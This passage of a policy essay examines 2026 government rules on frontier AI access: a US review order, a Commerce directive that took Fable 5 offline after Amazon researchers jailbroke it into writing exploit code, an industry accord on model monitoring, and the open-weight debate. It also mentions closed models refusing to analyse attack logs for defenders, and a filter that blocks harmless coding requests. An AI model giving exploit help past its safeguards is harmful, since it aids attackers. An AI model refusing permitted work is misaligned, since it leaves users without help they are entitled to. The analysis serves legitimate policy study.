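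Developers take part voluntarily, and this part of the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer that disputes its classification cannot appeal under it.

The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, which leaves a serious gap in addressing the risk of an engineered pandemic. A model that could guide a beginner through making a virus would not meet it unless the model was also good at hacking.

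The order does more for defenders. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Small defenders and overloaded maintainers need this help, but the order depends on money Congress has already provided.

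The preview could also leave defenders less time. In the earlier calculation, with the shorter open-weight lag, they had 35 days to find flaws that they could still patch before attackers caught up. A 30-day preview would leave them only 5 days if open-weight developers kept advancing during it. The government could avoid this loss by vetting partners during the preview.

By August there was a framework for these reviews, but the White House had no plans to publish it. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the framework exempted open-weight models made by US companies. If that is right, the exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. Since nobody can recall published weights, open-weight models need testing before release more than any others. Supporters could reply that open-weight models usually trail the closed ones the government has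 already seen. That is an argument for applying one capability threshold to both kinds, since weak open models would then pass easily.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies had read the unpublished White House AI review framework, while most open-source developers had not. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and asked whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The licensing label is partly fair, since OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol in June at the administration's request. But developers can still legally refuse such requests, which a real licensing system would not allow.

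### The directive that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the government used compulsion instead. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which it had released on 9 June. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Before the order, Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that made it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, officials learned of this through Amazon's chief executive.

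The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, although the directive did not require it to cut off Americans. Those who lost access included the Project Glasswing partners who were using Mythos 5 for defence.

Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce does not publish these letters and has used them fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment going to China, but it calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

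Bloomberg obtained and published the letter four days later. The letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the regulation an odd choice, because the order covered foreigners from every country and did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

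It is also doubtful whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if somebody "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer but never sees the weights. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

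The government could reply that access amounts to release because foreigners can copy a model's abilities through distillation. According to Harvard Law Review, however, sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States is not an export under the same rules, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code. The comparison is persuasive, but less so if distillation happens on the industrial scale that Anthropic itself alleges. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive, but the government withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the point.

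Commerce began lifting the controls on 26 June, when it allowed a list of US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the rest on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though the filter also stops harmless coding requests more often. Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, reviewed the safeguards before Commerce lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for research.

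Fortune (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the work as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. That standard is much vaguer than a repaired filter and gives other developers little idea of how to avoid a similar order.

Anthropic says that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. If so, the technique gave attackers nothing new and added almost no risk. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others can check it by repeating the test. The government still had some reason to worry, because a bypass found within three days of launch might have been the first of many. A pause of a few days for testing would have been easier to justify. The suspension lasted eighteen days, which is 8 to 15 per cent of the four to seven months for which closed models usually stay ahead in hacking,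 so it used up a noticeable part of the defenders' head start.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low for added capability. Governments could use a public scale to decide when to step in, but the companies it would restrain should not write it alone.

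Earlier in June, before the directive, Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes his conditions, which were a third-party assessment, a power limited to four named risks, including cybersecurity and biological weapons, and protection against political favouritism. The directive concerned cybersecurity, one of the four risks, and followed a warning from another company, but it offered no visible protection against favouritism. Just Security reports speculation that the government singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Nobody has shown this to be true, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the order is unpublished.

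### The White House accord and what followed

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and no single testing method. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

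The companies met officials again on 3 December. They agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was quoting a White House statement. The companies also promised a timetable by 31 December for technical controls in areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity.

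These promises address dangers inside the AI developers. For example, an auditor with access to OpenAI's test logs might have noticed the warnings that came before the Hugging Face attack. But none of the promises determines who may use a model.

Congress may go further. Tam describes bipartisan bills that would require independent audits, evaluations before deployment and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law. Democrats won both houses in November and appear eager to investigate AI companies, though it is unclear what legislation they will pursue (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for tighter rules (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*).

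### How Europe and China treat open models

The EU AI Act sets a public threshold of $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations used in training, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk." The European Commission can also designate other models on grounds listed in the Act. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

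A developer can skip much of the technical documentation that the act otherwise requires if it publishes a model's weights under a free and open licence, along with information about the model's design and use. It must still respect copyright and summarise its training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, whereas the reported American approach exempts open models from review.

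Counting operations is simple, and a developer can do it before training starts, but the count is a poor guide to danger. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 considerably better at hacking than GLM-5.2 by training the same base model further, and a small biological design tool may never come near the threshold.

The act also lets the Commission demand information, test models itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified criteria for the American threshold. But the EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" without defining it. RUSI also says that developers hesitate to open their models to the EU's AI Office because it is their regulator. The power to order a withdrawal is nearly useless against models with open weights.

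China's government encourages open models. Its global AI plan of July 2025 called for international open-source communities. Free Chinese models also win the country influence abroad. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. American restrictions help this strategy. Allied users who lost access to Fable 5 overnight had a new reason to prefer a model that the US government could not switch off.

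China's national safety framework from September 2025 also warns that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that faults in an open model spread to products built on it. China's binding rules mostly cover services offered to the Chinese public, which may need a security assessment before launch. They appear to leave the publication of weights largely to the developer. These rules protect people in China better than people elsewhere, who can download a Chinese model and run it without the service's filters.

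### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and Palantir were among the first to sign the industry letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, and Google, OpenAI and SpaceX backed it later, according to Shivam. The letter argues that open weights spare small companies the cost of training a model from scratch, stop the gains from AI from concentrating in a few hands, and give organisations control over their own data. It also defends distillation as a normal engineering method and calls for narrow legal remedies against theft.

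Three days later Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, in which Microsoft, IBM, Adobe, SpaceX and more than 30 other companies develop and share security tools. For example, Nvidia is contributing software for supervising AI agents, and Microsoft is contributing tools for finding bugs. Google and OpenAI did not join. The alliance relies heavily on the Hugging Face case, where an open-weight model analysed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions after closed models had refused to do so.

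Its best argument is that no government order can take a downloaded model away from defenders. The month before, a government order had cut off their access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Anthropic supported neither the letter nor the alliance. Besides Amodei's doubts about safeguards, the strongest argument for its position is that a mistaken release is permanent, while a restriction can be reversed. The government lifted its restriction on Fable 5 after 18 days.

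The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, also opposes restriction. Libertarians can appeal to free speech as well as to competition. In 2000, a US appeals court held in a case about encryption software that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Courts have not decided whether it also protects model weights, which are billions of numbers that no person can read.

Others would forbid publication only for models above a stated level of capability. Ordinary open models would stay unrestricted, which is compatible with much of the letter, since it objects to restricting open weights as a category. But somebody has to choose the level. In the British and American test, Kimi K3 took over the simulated company network in one of ten attempts. A ban on any model that succeeded even once would have stopped its release, while a ban that applied only after five successes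 in ten would have allowed it. Since others can train a published model further, the threshold should be well below the level that people fear.

Companies on both sides would profit from winning. Nvidia sells the chips needed to run downloaded models, and cloud companies such as Microsoft rent out the computers. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and strict limits on distillation would protect that business. Google and OpenAI publish some models and keep their best ones closed, so they could support the letter without giving up much. These interests are a reason to rely on tests that outsiders can repeat, though they don't make either side's arguments wrong.

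### What a national rule can reach

Suppose six American and four Chinese developers can each build a dangerous model. Any one of them might publish it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each American developer has a 2 per cent chance of publishing and each Chinese developer has a 25 per cent chance, the chance that at least one publishes is about 72 per cent. An American ban that worked perfectly would lower it only to 68 per cent. These figures are invented, but the strongest open-weight models of 2026 did come from China.

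The European Union can reach somewhat further, because its AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer models in Europe and allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Such fines would do little to deter a company with no European business.

Export controls have so far not applied to published weights because, as Reddie explains, nobody can contain a file that has already spread around the world. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The table compares the main candidates, and its entries are judgements.

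| Where a government intervenes | What this could prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of weights | Releases by developers in that country | Releases from abroad |
| Download sites | Easy downloads by casual users | Copies on foreign sites or private drives |
| Cloud computing | Large-scale misuse on rented machines, if the provider looks for it | Small models and privately owned machines |
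| Advanced chips | Some training of strong models abroad | Models that already exist |
| DNA synthesis | Orders for dangerous sequences, whatever model the buyer used | Cyberattacks, and suppliers that do not check |

Of these, only chip controls could lengthen the lag before foreign developers publish equally strong models. Vetting, patching and installing take about 87 days in total however long the lag is, so defenders could spend all the added time searching for flaws. Doubling the shorter lag from 122 to 244 days would more than quadruple their search time, from 35 days to 157.

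But people smuggle chips. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. Members of Congress want stricter controls in the year-end defence bill. Developers may also be able to rent computers abroad instead of importing chips. Shortages also encourage Chinese companies to improve their own chips.

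Compulsory checks on DNA orders would probably reduce biological risk more than any rule about model weights. Cyberattacks have no comparable physical step to check. Governments can ask cloud companies to look for attacks run on their machines, but a patient attacker can buy a few computers instead. Beyond that, governments have to rely on slowing foreign developers and getting software fixed sooner.

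### Testing whether a rule works

People subject to an access rule should be able to find out what triggers it, whom they can appeal to, when it ends and why the government applied it. The American and European rules differ greatly on these points.

| Rule | Threshold | Appeal | Time limit | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US preview under the June order | Classified | None in the order | Up to 30 days | None required |
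| Fable 5 directive | None stated | No special procedure, though people could sue | None | None, and the letter became public only through the press |
| EU designation for systemic risk | Published | The developer can object and go to court | None, but the developer can ask for a new assessment after six months | The Commission publishes a list of designated models |

An agency can publish the capability and the level that count toward a threshold while keeping the test questions secret. This can prevent most attempts by developers to train a model to score just below the threshold, which is the usual objection to making it public. For instance, the agency could say that a model meets the threshold if it takes over a defended practice network in three of ten attempts, without revealing how the network works.

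An appeal should go to someone other than the official who made the decision, and it has to be quick. A ruling that takes six months comes too late if open-weight models match the restricted model in five. Defenders who lose access need their own right to appeal, since the developer may prefer to settle quietly with the government.

A restriction should also expire unless the government renews it with new evidence. Thirty days would be a sensible first limit for a hosted model, which is enough time to repeat a test like Amazon's. The government should lift the restriction sooner if an open-weight model reaches the same capability.

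The reasons published for a restriction can leave out the details of an exploit or a virus, but they should include a prediction that people can check later. It could be how many serious flaws defenders will patch during the restriction, or how soon an open-weight model will match the restricted one. If Commerce had published such a prediction on 12 June, anyone could now compare it with what happened.
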